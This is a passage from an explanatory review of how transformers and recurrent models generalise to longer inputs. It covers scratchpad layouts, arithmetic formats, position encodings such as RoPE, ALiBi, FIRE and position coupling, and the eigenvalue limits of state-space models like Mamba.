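*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* measures this difference with globality, the smallest number of input tokens that reveal something about the answer beyond what the token counts for the whole input reveal. For the parity of the first *k* bits of a string at least twice that long, globality is *k*, because any smaller group of bits fits an odd or an even answer equally well. Writing out the running parity lowers globality to 2. The paper conjectures that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if globality stays constant as inputs grow.

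It tests this on a task where the input lists the links of a network that forms either one ring of 2*n* points or two separate rings of *n*, and the model must say whether two given points are connected. No set of *n* − 1 links can distinguish the two cases, so globality is at least *n*. When *n* was 7 or more, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps. Models that wrote out the path from one of the points learned it easily.

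However, easy steps were not enough for the model to solve longer problems. In another experiment, every network had 24 points, but the written path had 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The model soon became perfect on the training distribution but failed on the longer paths. The test inputs were no longer than the training inputs, so the failure must have come from the longer sequence of written steps.

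### Finding the right place in a longer text

Anil and colleagues put the scratchpad after the input. For 01101, the model reads the five bits and a marker, then writes 0 1 0 0 1. To write each value, it needs the previous value and the matching input bit, which is *n* tokens back in a string of *n* bits. A model trained on strings of up to 20 bits has never had to look back 30 tokens for its next bit, as it must from the first step on a 30-bit string. This fits the finding that the models often got even the early steps wrong on long strings.

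Fine-tuning on these scratchpads gave nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but the models failed on longer inputs much as they had without scratchpads. The same happened in variable assignment, where the scratchpad copied the program and added each variable's value after the line that set it. Anil and colleagues considered three causes: the position encoding, a learned tendency to stop too early, and irrelevant tokens that draw attention away from the right one. Adding filler tokens to keep lengths and distances constant had helped only partly, and they concluded that irrelevant tokens were the main problem.

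Liu and colleagues put each intermediate result next to the bit that produced it. If E and O mark whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, the text for 01101 becomes 0 E 1 O 1 E 0 E 1, and the model adds the final O. The two tokens it needs for each result are always the last two. They also biased attention towards recent tokens. Transformers trained this way on 40-bit strings kept perfect accuracy up to 128 bits, the longest tested. They also stayed accurate on 40-bit strings when the share of ones ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, a change that reveals whether a model is counting the ones.

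Without the attention bias, the scratchpad did not improve performance on longer strings, because a model can ignore the written states and count the bits as before. The bias makes distant bits hard to use, so the easiest remaining solution is to update the latest state. It would probably not have fixed the scratchpads of Anil and colleagues, because the next bit there is a whole string length away.

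With this layout, the model must process the bits one after another, so it loses the speed of a parallel solution, and the surrounding software must insert each predicted state before the next bit. The layout suits only tasks in which the steps follow the order of the input and the state is short enough to write after each step. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the placement of the steps also affects the amount of training data needed.

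### Worked examples in the prompt

Anil and colleagues had more success when they put a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They used the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model and the coin-flip version of parity. Each problem listed numbered events, such as a named person flipping the coin or leaving it. The solution repeated the list, giving each event's number, the person's name and the side of the coin then facing up. Given examples with only a few flips, the model wrote out solutions for 20 flips with accuracy well above chance.

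The format may be part of the reason. The numbers and names let the model find the next event by its content, whereas with a row of identical-looking bits it must rely on position. The researchers did not isolate this effect, though they found that counting up or down made little difference.

Fine-tuning on coin problems that came with worked examples raised accuracy on both short and long problems. Fine-tuning without examples also helped on shorter problems but left the model worse on the longest ones than before. The pretrained model did poorly on variable assignment and on a more artificial version of the coin task, and both kinds of fine-tuning failed in a similar way on longer inputs for these tasks. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with examples can build on an ability to extend a procedure if pretraining has already produced one, but that a skill learned during fine-tuning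 has the usual weakness on longer inputs. They leave a rigorous test of this idea to later work.

### Four ways to write a sum

In arithmetic, changing the layout of the numbers can remove some of the same difficulties without a separate scratchpad. The table shows one sum in four formats.

| Format | The sum | What it makes easier | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 957 + 68 = 1025 | Nothing | Foreseeing carries and matching digits |
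| Digits reversed | 759 + 86 = 5201 | Carries | Matching digits in longer numbers |
| Padded with zeros | 00957 + 00068 = 01025 | Matching digits, up to the chosen width | Foreseeing carries |
| Index markers | c9 b5 a7 + b6 a8 = d1 c0 b2 a5 | Matching digits, as far as the markers go | Foreseeing carries |

In the plain format, the model must write the leading 1 first, and that digit depends on a carry from the tens that passes through the 9 in the hundreds.

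Reversing the digits lets the model start with the units. It writes 5, because 7 + 8 = 15, and carries 1. It doesn't need a separate scratchpad for the carry, because it can recover the carry from the previous column and the digit written there. After writing the 2, for example, it can look back at the digits 5 and 6. They sum to 11, so a written 2 means that a carry came in, the total was 12, and another carry goes out. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five others: the current pair, the previous pair and the last digit written. The drawback is that the user must reverse both the input numbers and the answer, since ordinary text puts the highest digit first.

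Padding with zeros gives both numbers the same width. With five places, matching digits are always six tokens apart, so if training and test sums share that width, the model sees no new distances at test time. But the user has to choose the maximum width in advance, and the shortest sum takes as many tokens as the longest. The upper places of short training sums also contain only zeros, so the model gets no practice at adding other digits there. Padding can also introduce errors, as it did in the Neural GPU's multiplication.

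Index markers label each digit with its place, so the model can find the digit that pairs with a7 by looking for another *a*. The model can then search by content instead of by position, which worked on much longer inputs in Urrutia and colleagues' chain-following tasks. The markers roughly double the number of tokens, and the user must add them to every input. The model also needs to have seen the markers in training. Nogueira and colleagues' models, trained on up to 15 digits, failed at 20 digits, where the five highest place markers were new to them. One solution is to start the labels at a random letter in each training sum, so that short sums together cover the whole alphabet.

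Markers do not shorten a chain of carries. In Zhou and colleagues' study of short programs, models trained on random sums with markers still failed on long chains. Combining markers with reversed digits addresses both difficulties. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) object that such formats are specific to addition and may not help with other tasks.

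### Limiting what each step reads

A more general approach is to design the scratchpad so that each step needs only a small part of the text. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* proposes an inductive scratchpad for tasks in which the same operation updates a state repeatedly:

*s*ₖ = *g*(*Q*, *s*ₖ₋₁)

*Q* is the question, *s*ₖ is the state after step *k*, and *g* is the operation to learn. Special tokens separate the states. While the model writes a new state, a mask hides every earlier state except the last one, and the position numbers restart as if that last state came directly after the question. The model's input at the twelfth step therefore has the same form as at the second. On the 24-point networks, models trained this way on 6-step paths could follow 12-step paths, which models using the ordinary scratchpad could not.

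The question remains visible, so the model still has to find the right digit or bit in a longer input. For parity, the researchers inserted random spaces between the bits, which spreads them over more positions, and had the scratchpad refer to those positions. Models trained on up to 30 bits worked on up to 50 or 55, depending on the seed. The same method extended addition from 10 digits to 18. A second method, which shifts the two numbers along at each step, extended addition from 4 digits to 26, or 6.5 times the training length, but it needs random extra tokens in the input. The five earlier methods that the paper lists reached about 1.1 to 3 times their training length, though their models and formats differed.

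Hou and colleagues base their scratchpad on the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. In their Turing Programs, each line is a copy of the previous one with small changes. For 4324 + 139, the first line is 432e+13j(1,3), where *e* and *j* stand for 4 and 9 and mark the current pair of digits, 1 is the carry, and 3 is the answer so far. The next line, 43c+1d(0,63), drops the finished pair, adds 2, 3 and the carry, and puts 6 in front of the 3. The last line is the answer, 4463.

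Any computation that a Turing machine can do has a scratchpad of this kind. The approach relies on copying, and transformers can learn to copy strings longer than those in training if they use a suitable position encoding. Hou and colleagues used an encoding that restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets the others attend to everything in a 500-token window. A line for two 100-digit numbers has a little over 200 tokens, so the window always reaches back to the matching part of the previous line.

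Models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits got 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. They got about 97 per cent right when multiplying 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers. Another model carried out a simple training algorithm that updates two weights after each data point. It was trained on sets of up to 50 points and was right more than 95 per cent of the time on sets of 80, allowing for small rounding errors. Accuracy on longer sums still varied considerably across five random seeds.

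The text grows quickly because each digit of the answer requires a new copy of most of the problem. By a rough count, adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 15,000 tokens. If any wrong token makes the answer wrong, a model with 98 per cent accuracy makes about one error in 740,000 tokens. Hou and colleagues call the scratchpads potentially very long and cumbersome, and present the results mainly as evidence that length generalisation is possible.

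Their evidence for arbitrary algorithms is also limited to single steps. They trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines, and the models predicted the next line almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. But even rare errors could build up over many steps.

Repeated sequences in the input may be a further weakness. Hou and colleagues prove that a short program in a version of RASP can simulate a Turing machine for many steps. The program copies by finding where the last few symbols occurred before and writing what came next, which requires that no sequence of that length occurs twice in the input. Random digits mostly satisfy this condition, but a number such as 99999999 breaks it. The trained models may not copy in this way, but the arithmetic tests used random digits, so they provide little evidence about how the models handle long rows of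 nines.

In a summarised chain of thought, the model writes some working, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone, which shortens the text it has to read. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove that this text then needs to grow only with the memory a computation uses, not with its number of steps. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic search. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their working failed once the text passed a certain length. Larger models handled longer texts, but raising numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

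### Hiding finished sub-computations

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* examines models that give each sub-problem a separate text. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, a recursive model opens a new text for square(double(2)) and, within that, another for double(2). The innermost text returns 4, the next returns 6, and the outer one computes 6 + 1 = 7. Each inner text passes back only its answer, so the model never processes the working again.

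The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought, which keeps the whole calculation in one text. Both models had the same six-layer design and were trained on the same expressions. The recursive model learned to solve new expressions from the training distribution with somewhat fewer examples, but the ordinary model caught up. The researchers then trained both on calculations of up to 595 tokens, including all the working, and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

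| Length factor | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The ordinary model's accuracy soon falls to about 10 per cent, roughly the score for guessing a digit. The recursive model's accuracy declines on the longest calculations partly because some sub-problems are longer than any in training. Without those cases, its accuracy in the last row rises from 76.4 to 85.0 per cent.

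These figures do not show that the ordinary model had learned a shortcut. Both models learned a separate vector for each position, so the ordinary model had no trained vectors beyond position 595. The recursive model avoided most of this problem because its texts were short.

A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers planted a known shortcut in the training data. One version used expressions like add(square(square(*Z*)), *Y*), where *Z* is a longer calculation. The researchers chose *Y* so that the final answer always equalled the value of *Z*. For example, if *Z* is 3, squaring twice gives 81, and only the last digit, 1, is kept. *Y* is then 2, so the answer is 3. A model given the whole text can copy the earlier 3, but the recursive model receives only the 1 and the 2 for the final addition. It cannot work out *Z* from the 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when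 squared twice.

In the test, the researchers changed *Y*. With *Y* = 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies still outputs 3. They built six such tests, each with 300 expressions, and recorded how often the ordinary model gave the answer the shortcut would produce. All figures in the table are percentages measured after the change.

| Planted shortcut | Recursive model correct | Ordinary model correct | Ordinary model follows shortcut |
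|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier result | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Copy a number from a discarded calculation | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| Add the first three results inside *Z* | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Add the last three results inside *Z* | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Add the positions of zeros among the results | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Check whether the answer falls at an odd or even position | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

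Before the change, the ordinary model got at least 99.7 per cent of answers right in every version. Its later errors were systematic. In the last version, guessing yes or no would score 50 per cent, but the model scored 9.7 per cent because it kept following a rule that had become wrong.

The experiment shows that a model may use irrelevant intermediate steps when they predict the answer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training data contain such patterns. The recursive model also had an advantage by design, because the researchers hid every planted shortcut from it. They left out versions in which the final step revealed the hidden value, because the recursive model could then have learned the same shortcut. Separate texts therefore protect only against shortcuts that lie outside the current sub-problem. They would not stop a model from learning the lookup table for parity if it received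 the whole bit string as a single sub-problem. They also require training data that mark where each sub-problem starts and ends, and software that opens and closes the texts while the model runs.

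## Choosing a position encoding

Index markers add tokens to the text to show each digit's place. A position encoding can supply similar information without these extra tokens. It also determines which positions and distances are new to the model when an input is longer than those in training.

### How position enters attention

For the token at position *i*, each attention head computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from every token it can attend to. The score for the token at position *j* is the dot product of the query and that token's key. A position encoding can modify the token vectors, modify the queries and keys, or add a number to the score.

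With learned absolute positions, the model stores one vector for each position number and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. Training adjusts only the vectors it uses, so the vectors for later positions keep their random starting values, as *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) points out. A model trained on 20-token inputs therefore adds noise to the last ten tokens of a 30-token input. The original transformer calculated its position vectors from sine and cosine waves, so every position has a defined vector. But *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) notes that models with absolute positions of either kind usually do badly on longer inputs.

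Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is the usual choice in large language models. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position *m*:

(*k*₁, *k*₂) → (*k*₁ cos *m*θ − *k*₂ sin *m*θ, *k*₁ sin *m*θ + *k*₂ cos *m*θ)

Each pair rotates at its own fixed speed θ. Because queries rotate in the same way, position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token completes a circle about every six tokens, so 20-token inputs cover all its angles. A pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token has turned only 0.19 radians at a distance of 19, the largest in a 20-token input. At a distance of 100 it has turned 1 radian, which never happened in training.

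Another group of encodings leaves the vectors alone and adds a bias to the score. Zhou and colleagues, the team that trained models on 40-digit sums, write this as

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ + *b*(*i*, *j*)

The T5 language model learns one bias for each distance or range of distances, and all distances beyond a threshold share the same bias. Every distance therefore has a bias, but the model can't distinguish between very long distances.

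ALiBi adds a fixed penalty, *b*(*i*, *j*) = −*r*|*i* − *j*|, to each attention score. If *r* is 0.5, the penalty lowers the score of a token ten places back by 5, which divides its weight by about 148. The formula works at any distance but makes it hard to attend to distant tokens. This helps when the next step needs only the latest tokens, as in the parity scratchpad that Liu and colleagues combined with a bias of this kind. It suits addition poorly, because the matching digits are separated by the length of an entire number.

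FIRE learns the bias as a function of relative distance:

*b*(*i*, *j*) = *f*(ψ(*i* − *j*) / ψ(max(*L*, *i*))), with ψ(*x*) = log(*cx* + 1)

Here *f* is a small neural network, and training also sets *c* and *L*. The distance *i* − *j* can't exceed *i*, so *f* only receives ratios between 0 and 1, however long the input is. With *c* = 1 and a small *L*, a token 10 places back from position 20 has a ratio of 0.79, and one 50 places back from position 100 has a ratio of 0.85. The drawback is that a given distance no longer has a fixed ratio. A token 10 places back from position 100 has a ratio of only 0.52.

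The last option is to use no position encoding, known as NoPE. It can work in models whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, because the number of visible tokens reveals the position. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly at position *t* gives the marker at the start of the text a weight of 1/*t*. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the first layer of such a model can recover position numbers and that later layers can turn them into distances.

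*Position Coupling* proves that rearranging the tokens of a question doesn't change how a one-layer model without position encoding starts its answer, as long as the last token stays the same. The model therefore can't distinguish 12 + 34 from 21 + 43, and its best possible score is 6.2 per cent on 3-digit sums and 0.13 per cent on 5-digit sums.

### Drawing positions at random

Training can cover high position numbers without using long inputs. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) draws position numbers at random from a range larger than any test length and keeps them in order. A five-token input might have positions 12, 87, 140, 311 and 452. Models trained this way on up to 40 tokens did much better at lengths of 41 to 500 than models with earlier encodings. Training ran at 168 steps a second, compared with 22 for training on 500-token inputs.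 However, neighbouring tokens no longer have consecutive numbers, so a rule such as "look exactly one place back" becomes harder to learn.

A gentler method, called PoSE, splits each training input in two and leaves a random gap between the position numbers of the two pieces. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) combined it with rotary encoding on a version of parity in which only the bits marked in the input matter. The training inputs had 20 to 50 tokens, and the number of relevant bits varied up to a maximum.

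When training inputs had at most 8 relevant bits, the models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens, ten times the training length. Accuracy fell rapidly when test inputs had more relevant bits than any training input, even at familiar lengths. Varying the positions let the models handle longer inputs, but not more relevant bits. This agrees with the team's theory, which guarantees length generalisation for an idealised model if each output depends on a small, fixed number of tokens. In ordinary parity, that number grows with the length of the input.

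Training a model on all the positions it will use is not enough to make it solve longer sums. *Position Coupling* trained models with learned absolute positions, numbered from a random starting point in each example, and the models still failed on sums longer than those in training.

### No encoding is best for every task

In the best-known early comparison, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. They trained on lengths of up to 20 and tested on lengths of up to 40, with three seeds per task. NoPE ranked first on average, closely followed by the T5 bias. ALiBi was in the middle, and rotary and sine-wave absolute position encodings did worst. The attention patterns of the NoPE models were most similar to those of the models with the T5 bias.

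An average rank compares the encodings with each other but doesn't show whether any worked well. The longest test inputs were only twice the training length, and the study did not include FIRE. Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion on addition with reversed digits and index markers. After training on up to 40 digits, the best FIRE model was nearly perfect at 100 digits, while the accuracy of the best models with NoPE, rotary encoding or a logarithmic distance penalty clearly declined beyond 60.

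In the same study, some techniques that helped one encoding harmed another. Random positions greatly improved FIRE but made the logarithmic penalty much worse. Random spaces between digits slightly helped rotary encoding and the logarithmic penalty but badly harmed FIRE and NoPE. Without index markers, FIRE and NoPE did poorly even on new 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on.

More recent evidence also weighs against a single ranking. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, different tasks needed different encodings for length generalisation. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates the effect of new distances from that of new positions by fixing every input at 256 tokens in both training and testing. The model had to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in testing.

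All three encodings did well at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best and rotary encoding did worst. The 256-token inputs contain all the distances used in the test, so untrained angles can't explain the rotary result. The model had encountered those distances but had never needed to copy across them. Training on a wider range of delays widened the range the models could handle, but less than proportionally.

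The advantage of using no position encoding (NoPE) depended on model size. Small NoPE models had trouble learning to copy even at the trained delays, while ALiBi and rotary encoding were much more stable. The main results are also the best of five runs, and models were given the correct earlier tokens for each prediction, so errors could not build up. Encoding may matter less when a pretrained model's window already covers the task. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models with more than a billion parameters on their short tasks, they found no difference between encodings in a preliminary test.

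### A strong result that depends on the seed

Zhou and colleagues obtained their 100-digit result, 2.5 times the longest training length, by combining FIRE, random positions, reversed digits and index markers. They trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on 30 million sums and tested it on 1,000 sums of each length.

Models trained on longer sums could handle longer inputs, both in digits and as a multiple of the training length. Those trained on up to 10 digits did not work beyond 10, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits reached 25, 45 and 100. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold, to 268 million, made FIRE models trained on up to 30 or 40 digits worse on long sums. A model with only 5 million parameters, trained on up to 40 digits, got 80 per cent of 100-digit sums right.

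Changing only the starting weights had made accuracy on long sums vary widely across the team's ten runs. To separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order, the team combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. Accuracy on long sums varied greatly between orderings even with the same starting weights, although some starting weights were much less affected than others. Accuracy also fluctuated during training. Stronger weight decay made success slightly more likely but not reliable.

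The errors suggest that the successful FIRE models had learned a sound but slightly noisy procedure. More than 90 per cent of the wrong answers at 100 digits had a single wrong digit, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers. Errors were about as common with carries as without them, but random sums contain few long carries, so this is only weak evidence about long ones. Models with other encodings often misjudged where the sum began or ended and stopped too early. In a separate check, models trained on up to 10 digits were given 11-digit sums and often added the digits next to the ones they should have added.

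### Giving matching digits the same label

If the main difficulty is finding the right digits, the position encoding can mark them directly. Two teams proposed this independently in May 2024. *Position Coupling* gives digits with the same place value the same position number. For 653 + 49 = 702, it pads the numbers with zeros and reverses only the answer:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
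|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The starting number, 6 here, is chosen at random in training, so even short sums cover the whole range of position numbers. After the equals sign, the model adds the two digits numbered 8 (3 and 9) to get 12, and writes 2. It then adds the two digits numbered 7 (5 and 4) and the carry to get 10, and writes 0. Next it adds the two digits numbered 6 (6 and 0). As in any reversed sum, it can recover the carry from the previous column, here the three digits numbered 7 (5, 4 and the 0 it has just written). There is a carry, so it writes 7. The last place has no carry, so it writes 0.

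Each step uses the same few position numbers relative to the current one, whether the sum has 3 digits or 200. *Position Coupling* proves that one layer with two attention heads is enough for addition. If each token's vector has 64 entries, the construction works for numbers of up to about 8.4 million digits. In a trained one-layer model, one head attended to the two digits to be added and the other to the three digits that reveal the carry, as in the proof.

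The second version is Abacus, from *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). All numbers are reversed, without padding, and each digit is labeled by its place within its own number. In training, the labels start at a random value from 1 to 100. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits thus covers labels up to about 120, and the model can't go beyond that. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues report success at up to 120 digits, six times the training length, and this limit may come from the range of labels.

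The table lists these results alongside those from other work on addition. The scores are not directly comparable because the teams summarised their runs differently.

| Method | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Exact-match accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, random positions and index markers | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of 10 |
| Abacus, standard transformer | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 92.9% on average | Mean of 3 |
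| Abacus, with some layers applied twice | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% on average | Mean of 3 |
| Position coupling, one layer | 10 digits | 70 digits | Over 95% | Median of 8 |
| Position coupling, one layer | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of 8 |

A median above 95 per cent over eight runs is much better evidence of reliability than the best of ten. But for each run, the *Position Coupling* team chose the model with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so the test length influenced the choice and the scores are somewhat inflated. Depth made little difference up to five layers, but six-layer models did slightly worse. The team suspects that deeper models have more capacity to learn a shortcut.

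Position labels help only with the structure they describe. Abacus marks a digit's place within a number but not the number's place in a list. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers had up to 30 digits, models with Abacus sorted 69 per cent of lists correctly and models with FIRE 55 per cent. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, Abacus models sorted only 10 per cent correctly and FIRE models 21 per cent. In multiplication, the Abacus models were nearly perfect up to the training length of 15 digits but, as *Position Coupling* notes, did poorly beyond it.

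*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* gives each token two position labels, one for the digit's place and one for which number the digit belongs to. The model also writes a running total after each number, so each step adds only two numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 57, 105 and 201. After training on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, a two-layer model had a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90 per cent accuracy means about one error in 10,000 tokens. With the same running totals but NoPE or FIRE in place of the labels, models failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

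A version with three labels handled multiplication in which both numbers grow longer. The model wrote out the product of the first number and each digit of the second, then added these products. It trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and had a median accuracy of at least 78 per cent when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15.

### Do the labels solve part of the problem?

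Someone who labels the digits has already worked out which ones belong together. In variable assignment, the right label for the next step depends on the values in the program, and Golowich and colleagues say that supplying it would be "cheating" because part of the calculation would already be done. Matching the digits is also the part of addition that Zhou and colleagues consider hardest. A high score at 200 digits therefore shows that the model learned to add digits and carry, but not that it worked out which digits to add.

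*Position Coupling* accepts this limit. Its stated aim is to build the known structure of a task into a transformer, and it leaves tasks with hidden structure to future work. The follow-up on adding many numbers makes the same concession and notes that designing the labels still relies heavily on intuition. This is enough for someone who needs a model that adds long numbers, but the results are not evidence that transformers find the general rule from short sums alone.

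Abacus reveals less about the task to the model than position coupling does. A program can attach Abacus labels to any number in a text without knowing what the model will do with that number, although someone still has to reverse the digits. The same labels also worked for a model trained on an equal mix of addition and subtraction.

Golowich and colleagues trained a model to produce the labels itself. At each step, it predicts the next token and that token's position number, then uses both as input for the next step. On variable assignment with a scratchpad, this worked on inputs up to three times as long as those in training, for chains of two to five assignments. Rotary encoding with random gaps did much worse. A person still has to design the scheme, because the training examples include the correct position numbers, but the trained model runs without help.

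Another approach corrects the attention scores instead of labelling the digits. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists a result in which a model trained on 6-digit sums with Attention Bias Calibration got every 50-digit sum right without index markers. This method is not fully automatic either, since according to *Position Coupling*, its multiplication results required a second round of training with hand-made corrections to the attention scores.

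Some models other than transformers now achieve much larger length factors. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses a trainable version of a finite-state machine. Several of its models added 5,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most 3 digits, and others multiplied 1,000-digit numbers after training on at most 5 digits. These were the longest lengths tested, and the models also passed tests on specially structured numbers. But success varied with the training schedule, and further training did not always improve performance on longer numbers.

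## Recurrent models and the form of their state update

Position labels help a transformer find the tokens it needs at each step. A recurrent model doesn't need them for parity or permutation tracking, because the tokens arrive in the order in which it has to use them. It also applies the same learned function at every step, so on a long input only its state can have values that it didn't have in training. This reuse helps explain why the LSTMs that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained learned parity from so few strings.

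An LSTM is slow to train on long inputs, however. Its update is nonlinear, so a computer has to carry out the steps one after another. Most newer recurrent models, including state-space models, use a linear update:

*h*ₜ = *A*(*x*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*(*x*ₜ)

The matrix *A*(*x*ₜ) multiplies the old state, and the vector *b*(*x*ₜ) is what the token adds. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form:

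*h*₂ = *A*₂*A*₁*h*₀ + (*A*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

Hardware can therefore combine the steps in pairs, round by round, as in a computational shortcut.

The amount of computation depends on the form of the matrices. If the state has 128 numbers, computing the product of two full matrices takes about 2 million multiplications, while the product of two diagonal matrices, which scale each number in the state separately, takes 128. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes the computation required for full matrices as prohibitive. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, uses diagonal matrices for this reason, but they restrict which rules it can follow.

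### Flipping a sign

Parity shows the restriction with a state of one number. The state starts at 1, and *b* is zero. A 0 multiplies the state by 1, and a 1 multiplies it by −1. On 01101 the state goes 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, and the final negative value means odd. The sign stays correct for inputs of any length.

Multiplying by a positive number never flips the state's sign, and adding *b* doesn't help much. On a string of 1s, the state approaches a fixed value if the multiplier is between 0 and 1, and usually grows until it exceeds the computer's range if the multiplier is above 1. If the multiplier is exactly 1, the state is a running count, which the rest of the model must then convert into odd or even, a conversion that transformers also have trouble with.

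*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can't solve parity at every length if none of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales the state along particular directions, and for a diagonal matrix they are its diagonal entries. Mamba's matrices are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to it.

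Replacing each multiplier *s* with 2*s* − 1 fixes this by extending the range to between −1 and 1, without requiring more compute. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on inputs of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on inputs of 40 to 256. With the wider range, Mamba's chance-corrected score on parity rose from 0 to 100 per cent in the best of three runs. They also trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with this range. Training was stable, and the models predicted general text about as well as those with the original range.

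The multiplier has to be very close to −1. At −0.99, the state keeps about 82 per cent of its size after 20 ones, which causes no trouble in training. After 500 ones it keeps only about 0.7 per cent, and although its sign is still right, a small error elsewhere can outweigh the state. At −1.01, the state is 145 times its original size after 500 ones, a milder case of the runaway growth that Kamber and Parhi found with large learning rates. Li and Lu similarly found that, on parity and counting modulo 3, recurrent models with exact transitions kept their accuracy, while models whose state shrinks slightly at each step, such as Mamba, got worse as strings grew longer.

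Counting modulo 3 requires a state that cycles through three values, which repeated multiplication by the same real number can't produce, though it can alternate between two. The state has to be a pair of numbers that rotates by a third of a circle with each count, or equivalently a complex number with a complex multiplier. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear model needs complex eigenvalues, at least in products of its matrices, to count modulo any number that isn't a power of two.

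These proofs assume exact multiplication, so they don't cover the model in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* that tracks parity through rounding errors. That model has no negative eigenvalues and stores numbers as multiples of 1/25. On a string of one repeated symbol, rounding makes the state alternate between even and odd, which the exact update doesn't do.

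### When the order of updates matters

Multiplying by diagonal matrices gives the same result in any order, just as doubling and tripling a number does, so the multipliers in Mamba carry no information about the order of the tokens. The added term *b* does carry this information, because earlier additions are multiplied more times than later ones.

In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) prove that this isn't enough. They consider tasks in which every update is reversible, such as parity and permutation tracking. At finite precision, one diagonal layer can track such a task at every length only if the order of updates doesn't affect the result. A model with *k* layers can track a task if the task breaks down into a chain of *k* simpler tasks in which order doesn't matter, each of which can control the next. Tracking permutations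 of three objects takes two layers, which divide the work as in the cardboard triangle example. S5 doesn't break down in this way, so no fixed number of diagonal layers can track it.

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues had proved a related limit by a different route, showing that Mamba and S4, an earlier model that uses the same matrix for every token, can solve only problems in TC0. Like transformers, they therefore can't track S5 at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. They also trained models on three tasks with 60 states each. A simple recurrent network and a state-space model with a full matrix that depended on the token each needed only one layer to succeed at every length tried. On tasks where the order of the inputs mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. Each model was tested on sequences as long as those it was trained on, so the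 experiment measured how many layers each task needs, not length generalisation.

DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model, offers a compromise between diagonal and full matrices. Its matrix has the form

*A* = *I* − β*kk*ᵀ

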